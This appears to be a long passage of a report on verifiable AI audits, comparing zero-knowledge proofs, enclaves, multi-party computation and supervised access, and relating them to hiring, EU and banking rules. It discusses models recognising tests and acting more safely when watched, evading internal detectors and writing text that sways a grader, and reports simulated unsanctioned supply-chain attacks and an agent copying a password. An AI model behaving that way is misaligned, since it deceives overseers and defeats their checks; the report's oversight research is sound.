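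Even an honestly run random test can miss rare failures. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of giving none in a suite of 1,000 prompts. Someone who asks 10,000 times would almost certainly get one. More proofs would make such a miss less likely, but only for prompts like those in the suite.

### The grader

A grader has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and for long test suites the grader is often another language model. If the auditor can see the replies, it can run the grader itself and no further proof is needed. If the replies must stay private, or the public has to trust the result without trusting the auditor, the provider also has to prove that the grader's output was computed correctly. In that case, the parties would commit to the grader's weights and instructions before the test.

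Grading the replies with a model as large as the tested one more than doubles the compute needed, because the grader has to process each prompt and reply along with its own instructions. With 500 tokens of instructions, grading the 1,000 replies would take another 3.8 GPU-hours at FlashProve's speed, and the combined text would be too long for FlashProve's window.

A proof that the grader ran correctly doesn't show that its judgements are correct. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies, a model that gives harmful replies 4 per cent of the time scores 2 per cent. The model's reply could also contain text that causes the grader to approve it. People therefore have to check a random sample of the grades, and the auditor can publish the grader's error rate on that sample alongside the score.

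*zkLLMPoT* describes a test that needs no grader. The auditor supplies a harmful request and a suitable refusal, and the provider proves how likely the committed model is to produce that exact refusal. This measure is simple enough to calculate inside the circuit. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But a model may score poorly because it refuses in different words, or it may have a fairly high probability of giving the supplied refusal and still comply more often than not. The score is therefore best treated as a rough indicator of what the model would write by itself.

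### Tools, scaffolding and filters

An agent's model can run commands, search the web and read files. Software called scaffolding carries out these actions and adds the results to the model's next input. FlashProve would prove that the model replied to a given input, but that input could contain false results. For example, if an agent under test tries to break into a practice server, the provider's scaffolding could answer every command with "connection refused". The agent would fail to break in, but every proof would still be valid.

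The best remedy is for the auditor to run the practice server and the other tools. If that isn't possible, whoever runs them can sign each result. The scaffolding is ordinary software, so the provider can commit to the code, and an auditor who is allowed to see it can rerun it on the recorded replies and tool results to check that it produces the same inputs to the model. If the code is secret, the provider has to prove that it ran correctly, which takes more computation.

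Many services also use filters outside the model to block harmful replies. If the model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests and the filter stops 95 per cent of those replies, the service gives harmful replies to 1 per cent of harmful requests. If the provider later turns off the filter, the rate rises to 20 per cent, but the commitment to the model and the proofs of inference stay valid. The provider should therefore commit to the filter too, and prove for each live reply that the filter ran and let it through.

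An auditor may need both the rate with the filter, which matters to customers, and the rate without it, which indicates what someone could do with stolen weights.

### Failed attempts and missing successes

A model's performance on a dangerous task depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the ability, through better instructions, more attempts or further training. Anthropic proposes that a provider could prove some of this effort. For instance, before releasing new code, the provider could prove that a specific model used at least a million tokens searching the code for security holes and found none. At FlashProve's speed, that proof would take about 2.5 GPU-hours.

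Such a proof establishes that the failed attempts took place, but it doesn't rule out other attempts. If a model finds the hole in 2 of 100 attempts, the provider could prove the 98 failures and leave out the two successes. To prevent this, the parties must fix the list of prompts and seeds in advance and count every missing transcript as a success. 孙 points out that Anthropic's proposal for regulators to monitor a company's chips with proofs of inference has a similar limit, because the proofs can't rule out that the company is training another model at the same time.

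Even with a fixed list, the attempts may be poor. A million tokens of poor instructions may achieve less than a thousand tokens of good ones. The auditor or invited outside experts can write the prompts, and publishing the number of attempts and the methods would let others judge the effort. Further training is harder to cover because it changes the weights. The provider would have to commit to the new version and prove that the agreed training produced it from the original, as ZkAudit does for small models. For a large language model, that proof would take far too much computation, so the auditor would probably have to supervise the training instead.

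### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that a prompt is a test and respond more cautiously. Suppose it gives harmful replies to 5 per cent of ordinary requests of a certain kind, but detects 90 per cent of the test prompts and gives no harmful replies to those. Its proved rate of harmful replies would be 0.5 per cent.

Neither a commitment nor a proof of inference would expose this, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. A language model's inputs also contain far more clues that it is being tested than a lending model's do. Test prompts often have an unusual style, obviously invented names or a task that is too neat.

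The auditor can make the test resemble ordinary use by taking prompts from real conversations, with the users' consent, and by running agents in realistic environments. It can also audit a random sample of live replies, as OATH does with lending decisions. The provider would prove that the committed model produced the replies, and the grader would score them. This measures how the model behaves in actual use, but ordinary users rarely make dangerous requests, so a random sample might include no replies to them.

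A proof could in principle also cover a check of the model's internal values for signs that it has recognised a test. In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider already commits to the network's intermediate values, and the parties could add a small detector that reads them. The proof would reveal how often the detector fired. The check would be only as reliable as the detector, and a provider that knew the detector could train the model to evade it.

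### Keeping the questions secret

The auditor can commit to a test suite in the same way that a provider commits to a model. It hashes each prompt with a random string, combines the hashes in a tree like the one in the 2020 decision-tree protocol, and publishes the hash at the root. The audit would then run as follows:

1. The auditor commits to the suite and fixes the grader, the scoring rule and the pass mark.
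2. The provider commits to the weights, system prompt, scaffolding and filter.
3. The two sides jointly generate the random seeds.
4. The auditor reveals the prompts to the provider and opens their commitments.
5. The provider runs the test and proves the replies or the score.

As in the escrow protocol, the commitments bind both sides before the auditor reveals the prompts. *zkLLMPoT* uses a similar order but lets the auditor choose the test texts after the provider has committed. This is simpler, but an auditor who favoured the provider could choose easy texts.

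The auditor can publish everything after a test with ordinary prompts, but publishing a test of dangerous capabilities could be harmful. A test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may need accurate technical questions, and its answer key would be useful to someone trying to make one. The model's best replies could be even more dangerous than the answer key. South and colleagues' simplest attestation makes the outputs public, and anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the reply, so proofs for such tests should go only to the auditor.

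To convince the public, the provider would have to prove only the score. Let $c_h$, $c_S$ and $c_g$ be commitments to the model $h$, the suite of prompts $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and the grader $g$, where $g$ returns 1 for a dangerous reply and 0 otherwise. The provider proves that it knows contents that open all three commitments and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(q_i,\,h(q_i)\big)\le t.$$

The public sees the commitments and the limit $t$ but not the prompts or replies. The proof must cover both models and all the prompts, and none of the systems above has yet demonstrated such a proof at this scale.

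The provider still sees the prompts because it needs them to run the model, so the auditor would need new ones for the next audit. A government might also refuse to show a company questions based on classified research. Running the test in an enclave could hide the prompts from the provider.

FlashProve could already support a partial solution that uses multiple-choice questions. The auditor sends the questions without the answer key, and the provider returns one letter for each, with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic measured this case, with a single output token after a prompt of up to about 1,000 tokens. A thousand questions would take about 2.6 GPU-hours. The auditor then marks the answers privately, so the provider never learns which were right. Such a test measures a model's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could guide someone through a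 long experiment.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge the suite. The auditor could have written trivial questions that every model passes or impossible ones that every model fails. Depending on the scoring, either would make a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous. The commitment offers some protection because the auditor can later open it to a second examiner with the necessary clearance, who can confirm that the audit used these questions and report on their quality without publishing them.

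## Attestable Audits and other alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave is a protected area of a processor. It runs code that its operator can't read or alter, and it signs a statement of what it ran. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave can keep the auditor's questions secret from the provider, so the auditor can reuse them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to run safety benchmarks on a language model.

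### Loading, measuring, running and signing

Each chip derives a signing key from a secret that the chip maker burns into it. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes, known as the measurement, to produce an attestation.

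An audit then takes six steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the scoring code.
2. A fresh enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the measurement together with that key.
3. The provider and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with the software they expect. The provider then sends its weights, and the auditor its questions and code, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
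4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the scoring code from tampering with the rest of the software, and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
6. When customers use the model, another enclave checks the model's hash against the log and signs each reply. This does the job of a proof of inference.

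The signature in step 5 of the paper's pseudocode covers the two hashes but not the result. In a working version, it would have to cover the result too, or someone could publish a different score with a valid signature.

A measurement shows which source code the software came from only once someone rebuilds the software from that code and gets the same hash. Even then, it doesn't show whether the test is any good. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes enclaves for scoring grant applications and stresses that an attestation can't show that a score was fair or scientifically correct.

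### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages to a chatbot, about 2 per cent of them attempts to get around its safeguards).

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
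|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a GPU. The paper reports a total cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches a CPU without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of the GPU.

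A million tokens would cost $58 at that price and take more than six days, whereas FlashProve could prove a million tokens from a far larger model for less than $8. So an enclave is cheaper than a proof only if it can use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with a GPU to have an overhead as low as five times.

The model also had to fit into the enclave's memory, so the team rounded its weights to 4 bits. A provider can get a signed record that the rounded model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The rounded model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model did on the GPU, although the two runs also used different context sizes. Their toxicity rates differed by one reply in 500, well within the sampling margin.

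### Gemini in a GPU enclave

Google DeepMind has since tested one of its own commercial models this way. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts covered hazards including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

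According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts or replies. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. AVERI's staff graded the replies to its prompts. The technical report gives no scores. It puts the overhead at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot.

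Both sides may want to hide code as well as data, and hidden code could leak secrets from the enclave. To prevent this, PySyft lets the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. But Gemini relied on some proprietary functions that Google's engineers couldn't replace in time, so nobody outside Google could check all of its code, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

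Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude. In this test, Google operated the cloud, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. The secrecy of AVERI's prompts therefore depended partly on the company being tested. Using another company's cloud would remove this conflict of interest, but Google would then have to send its weights there.

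Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken its enclave protections. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of what their enclaves protect against. An auditor should therefore ask who controls the building, especially if the provider runs the test in its own data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in San Francisco, suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

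Model size is another limit. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and according to the workshop summary, current enclaves are generally unsuitable for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise called for large gains in efficiency. Trask and colleagues plan to link many GPUs into one protected cluster.

### Secure multi-party computation on language models

Secure multi-party computation can hide the auditor's questions from the provider without relying on a chip maker. *Blind Justice* used it to hide customers' group membership. For a language model, the provider would split its weights into shares, the auditor would do the same with its questions, and the joint computation would reveal only the score.

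This is slow. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) timed SIGMA, a two-party protocol, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. With a 128-token prompt, each token of the reply took about 22 seconds. A 100-token reply took 38 minutes, so 1,000 such replies would take about 26 days. Fully homomorphic encryption is slower still. One system that Pal and colleagues cite needs about ten minutes for a single pass through a model with 110 million parameters.

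Most such protocols also assume that the parties follow the rules. Pal and colleagues found a way to check this with little computation. It works because a party that can't read its input can't tell which parts of it are tests. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and has the model process them separately so that they don't affect the reply. A trusted party has already computed the genuine model's outputs for those tokens, so a mismatch shows that a different model was used. Even one more training step changed the outputs by at least 471 on the team's scale, compared with at most 11 for ordinary variation between runs.

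A dishonest provider could still skip one token and hope that it isn't a test. With a 128-token prompt, this would work 98 per cent of the time. A second version therefore also adds one of 100 random disturbances to the prompt and looks for its traces in the output at every position. A provider that skips a token has to guess the disturbance, and has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

This second version was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, on the same model and hardware, but its guarantees are much weaker. A 1 per cent chance of escaping detection is far higher than a proof would allow, and parties who collude can defeat the check altogether. The small network that identifies the disturbance is also right only about 99 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, requiring a match at all 128 positions would reject an honest provider 72 per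 cent of the time.

The method also assumes public weights. To use it on a hidden model, someone would have to calculate the reference outputs without revealing the weights. Pal and colleagues suggest backing the reference outputs with a one-time zero-knowledge proof, which might let the provider calculate them itself.

FlashProve now proves replies from a much larger model at tens of tokens a second, so secure computation is no longer faster. Its remaining advantage is that it hides the questions without special hardware.

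### Supervised access

The oldest alternative is to let an auditor work with the model under a contract or through software that the provider controls. How much the auditor can learn depends on the kind of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending queries and reading replies is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can also see the weights and internal values can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The developer's code, documents and internal test results can also help them work out where to look for problems.

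In a 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulations increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but that tests of its behaviour can't settle the question because they show only what the model does.

Governments already have some of this access. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its experts work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, says the developers provided "deep system access". When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release in 2026, the AI Security Institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess its safety, according to the policy institute CEPA. Within a week, the AI Security Institute published a warning that the model could hack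 into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

A human examiner with access to a model can investigate behaviour that a fixed benchmark wasn't designed to test. Suppose a benchmark scores a coding agent only on whether its program works. The agent passes, but an examiner reading the transcript notices that it also copied a password it found. The examiner can rerun the task with an explicit ban on using passwords, or with signs that nobody is watching. If the provider allows it, the examiner can also check the model's internal activations for evidence that it recognised it was being tested.

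Transcripts can be very long, so the AI Security Institute has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators find the parts worth investigating and check their interpretation against the record. In September 2026 the institute's red team reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

Controlling which code runs on a model can protect the provider while still letting the auditor write new tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. A researcher wrote test code using a mock model and mock data, and Anthropic and the institute both approved it. An enclave then ran the code on GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, which stood in for a private model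 and private data.

The process took 28 minutes, but transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. At that rate, an examiner with 20 follow-up questions would need about nine hours to get approvals. Quicker approval would help, but a reviewer who hardly reads the code offers little protection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also studying confidential evaluation with OpenMined, under an agreement announced in March in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

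The main weakness of supervised access is that the provider usually decides who gets it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a set of independence rules for outside evaluators, because the hope of future access can still influence what evaluators report under those rules. Outsiders also have to trust the evaluators' findings unless the evaluators publish enough for others to repeat the work.

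### The four routes compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Secure multi-party computation | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | whoever checks the circuit | chip maker, whoever controls the machine, code reviewers | the parties not to collude and, usually, to follow the protocol | auditor to keep secrets and report honestly, provider to show the real system |
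| What stays hidden | weights from the auditor | weights from the auditor, questions from the provider | weights from the auditor, questions from the provider | whatever the contract or software protects |
| Cost | about 72 times the GPU time of running the model (FlashProve) | under 5% extra on a GPU by Nvidia's figure, 48 times the GPU price in the Amazon prototype | about 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | mainly experts' time |
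| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Llama-2-7B | unreleased models such as Claude Mythos |
| Open-ended investigation | no, each question needs its own proof | limited, both sides approve each program | very limited | yes |
| Can strangers check later? | yes, if the proof is public and needs no secret key | yes, if they trust the chip maker and the key hasn't leaked | not without an added proof | no, they rely on the auditor's report |

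### Which route its supporters prefer, and why

Supporters of enclaves emphasise that the technology can already protect both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present Google's pilot as a way to avoid choosing between handing over the prompts and handing over the weights. They acknowledge that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept tests confidential, but regard technical safeguards as a major step forward. Schnabl and colleagues add that enclaves could shift the cost of audits from regulators with small budgets to developers.

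The advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that nobody has to trust a chip maker. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered them prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. At the AViD workshop a month later, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described rapid progress, and the organisers concluded that real-time proofs for the most advanced models were increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve, which appeared in November, doesn't yet work in real time, but it is fast enough that Bicakci's objection no longer holds for models with tens of billions of parameters.

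Pal and colleagues recommend their method when the parties can be kept from colluding and a statistical guarantee is enough. A regulator and a provider might meet the first condition, but a statistical guarantee is harder to accept if a single forged reply could hide a dangerous ability.

### Combinations

The workshop summary concludes that meaningful assurance will probably require several methods, because each has different trust assumptions and ways of failing. The most direct combination is to generate a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. The auditor would first commit to the questions and the provider to the model. The enclave would keep the questions secret, and the proof would show that the score was correct. Someone who broke into the enclave could steal the questions and weights but couldn't forge the score. The proving software would have to run inside the enclave, and it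 would need at least as much computation as an ordinary proof.

An auditor can also run the same test in enclaves from several makers. Suppose each of three enclaves has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If the auditor accepts only a score that all three sign, an attacker has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being able to forge it. But all three hold the weights and the questions, so the chance of a leak rises from 5 to 14 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues point out this trade-off, which makes the approach better suited to a model whose weights are already public.

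Supervised access works well as a first stage. An examiner who found the agent copying passwords could turn that discovery into 1,000 test tasks. The provider could then prove each new version's score on them, and the public could check the proof without access to the model. The examiner would still need to return from time to time, because a new version may misbehave in ways the old tests don't cover.

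According to the workshop summary, attestations alone would probably not be enough for agreements between rival countries, because the country under inspection would control the data centre. The summary suggests adding measurements from outside the chips, such as power consumption, which give a rough picture of the work being done without exposing the model. Inspectors could also pick logged inputs at random and rerun them on hardware they trust. They would have to allow for harmless differences in the outputs, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result.

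## New York's bias-audit law, the EU AI Act and US bank supervision

Whether a company can use any of these methods to meet a legal duty depends on what the law requires it to show, and to whom. New York City requires employers to publish a statistic about their hiring software. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and, for a few kinds of system, examination by an outside body. US bank regulators expect experts to challenge a bank's models, while fair-lending law limits how those models may treat applicants.

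### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. A tool is covered only if its score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

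An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_j s_j}.$$

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 30 and 40 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the common 0.8 threshold, but New York City's law sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using the tool under this law if it publishes the result.

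A limit on the demographic parity gap can't replace this ratio, because different gaps can give the same ratio. Rates of 30 and 40 per cent give 0.75 with a gap of 10 points, while rates of 3 and 4 per cent give 0.75 with a gap of 1 point.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.11. A zero-knowledge proof of the legally required figure would be valid but would not reveal this difference.

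The auditor normally uses historical data from the tool's use. The data may come from several employers, but an employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records. Test data are allowed only when there are too few historical records for a meaningful audit, and the published summary must explain how they were produced. The auditor may not infer race from names and addresses, which rules out LinkedIn's method. The calculation excludes applicants whose category is unknown, but the employer must publish their number.

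An auditor using historical data needs the applicants' categories and results but not the model's weights, so trade secrets are a much smaller obstacle here than in most audits. A proof could add some assurance by showing that a committed model produced the recorded scores and that the totals are correct. It would also have to disclose the rates and ratios, because the employer must post them on its website, along with the number of applicants, the source of the data and the date of the audit.

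The proof could not show that the employer had supplied every record, that applicants' categories were correct or that the sample was large enough. If the same 30 and 40 per cent came from only 100 women and 100 men, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.51 to 1.10.

A proof also could not replace the auditor. The rules disqualify anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The auditor must exercise impartial judgement over the whole audit, which involves more than arithmetic.

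### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. A missing report didn't prove that an employer had broken New York's bias-audit law, since the employer might have decided that the law didn't cover its software.

New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the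 accuracy of its reviews. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

A proof doesn't help when an employer conceals its tool, because that employer won't supply one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department also reviewed the published audits inadequately. A proof could help there, since software could check the arithmetic of every audit automatically. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

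### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats AI for hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric used in the instructions for use. A provider could prove in zero knowledge that a system reaches its declared accuracy, but someone would still have to decide whether that accuracy was appropriate.

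Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also look for biases in the data and take steps to correct them. A proof could show that a committed dataset contains 12 per cent older applicants, but not that 12 per cent is the right share or that the records are accurate.

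Research has concentrated on a different part of the problem. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri surveyed the field in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) and found that most systems prove inference, while few deal with data preparation or training.

For hiring, credit and insurance, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system, so no outside auditor has to see a proof before the system goes on sale. Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, must be assessed by a notified body (an organisation designated by an EU country to do such assessments) if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the assessment rules for those products.

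Annex VII of the EU AI Act gives the notified body access in stages. The body examines the technical documentation and, where necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only by a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. National authorities that police products already on the market must meet a similar condition before they can demand source code.

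Article 92 allows the Commission itself to evaluate general-purpose models, such as large language models, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer could offer FlashProve proofs as evidence, but the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to accept them in place of access.

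Article 10 also lets providers process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete them afterwards and not pass them to other parties. Zero-knowledge proofs can help meet that last condition, because an auditor can check a fairness gap without receiving anyone's record. It is less clear whether secret sharing meets it, because sending another party a share that looks meaningless might still legally count as passing on the data.

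The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The final dates depend on the outcome of that proposal. Under the original timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

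### The replacement of SR 11-7

Uddin and colleagues designed ZK-SR117 around two US guidance documents from 2011, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 and the matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's 2011 bulletin.

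The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages a model so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

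Most of the ideas that Uddin and colleagues translated into proofs survive in the new text. Their mapping has nine rows:

| Control | Proposed proof | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | the model ranks cases as well as an approved benchmark | whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose |
| Outcomes analysis | the calibration error is within a limit | whether the limit is sensible |
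| Stress testing | small input changes have a limited effect | whether those changes resemble a real crisis |
| Fair lending | the gap between groups is within a limit | whether the gap has a legitimate cause |
| Ongoing monitoring | new data resemble the validation data | what to do when they don't |
| Independent validation | someone with a separate key signed the review | whether that person looked closely |
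| Documentation | hashes link the versions of the model, data and limits | whether the documents explain the model |
| Effective challenge | nobody has withdrawn the certificate | whether staff could and would object |
| Data cleaning | every row follows the published rule | whether the rule distorts the result |

The first row matches only part of the control. The Federal Reserve says a review of conceptual soundness covers a model's design, assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data. It accepts that comparison with other models may be more practical in some cases. The proposed proof would therefore be useful evidence, although an unsound model can also beat a benchmark.

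The rows on validation and challenge depend even more on people. Uddin and colleagues say that reviewers signing without real scrutiny is arguably the main way model oversight fails in practice, and they don't claim to solve this. A signature proves who approved a model and when. Under the new guidance, it may be worth less than before, because the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure.

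The team's own calibration test shows why somebody has to judge the numbers. The proofs for all 32 batches took about 15 seconds each to generate, and all of them verified. They gave a calibration error of 0.334, within 0.0004 of the figure that ordinary software gave for the same rows. But an average error of 33 percentage points would be very poor for a credit model.

The formula may be wrong. It compares the share of correct decisions in each bin with the average predicted probability. If the predicted probability is the probability of approval, a perfectly calibrated model can fail. Suppose a model correctly gives each applicant in a group a 20 per cent chance of approval, and so predicts refusal for all of them. Its predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, so the formula records an error of 60 points. A reviewer who understood calibration would probably question this, but the verification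 software only checks that the bank applied the formula.

Proofs may be more useful when a bank buys a model from a vendor. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to validate what they buy. The vendor could commit to its model and prove how accurate it is on the bank's own cases. The bank would still need to understand the model's design and the data behind it.

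### Fair-lending law after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. For decades Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate impact, meaning that a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without a legitimate business justification.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its fair-lending rules in a change that took effect on 21 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported the change in April. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for such a test. A neutral criterion breaks the rule only if the lender designed or used it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic,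 intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

This makes a proof of the demographic parity gap far less relevant to that regulation. A large gap might prompt an investigation, but evidence of intent is more likely to come from emails and meeting notes than from a model's weights.

The CFPB's rollback of fair lending rules may not last, and it doesn't cover every law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over it on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the industry argues pushes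 lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Lenders also generally can't ask applicants about race or sex, which they would need to know for an audit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* lists exceptions, including mortgage reporting and certain small-business loans. ZK-SR117 could use applicants' race because its data came from mortgage reports. An auditor of credit cards or car loans would usually have to estimate race, which introduces errors.

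Even when a lender has this information, it generally may not consider race or sex in any part of a credit decision. This restriction would normally rule out the separate cut-off scores for each group in the certification phase of OATH (2024). It also makes Rathi and colleagues' paired test uninformative for a lawful credit model, which doesn't take race as an input.

Age is different, and here the regulation contains a condition that a proof could check almost exactly. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a secret scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30 and 25 to those aged 30 to 61. The lender could commit to the scorecard and prove that

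$$p_{62+}\ge\max(p_{<30},\,p_{30\text{–}61}),$$

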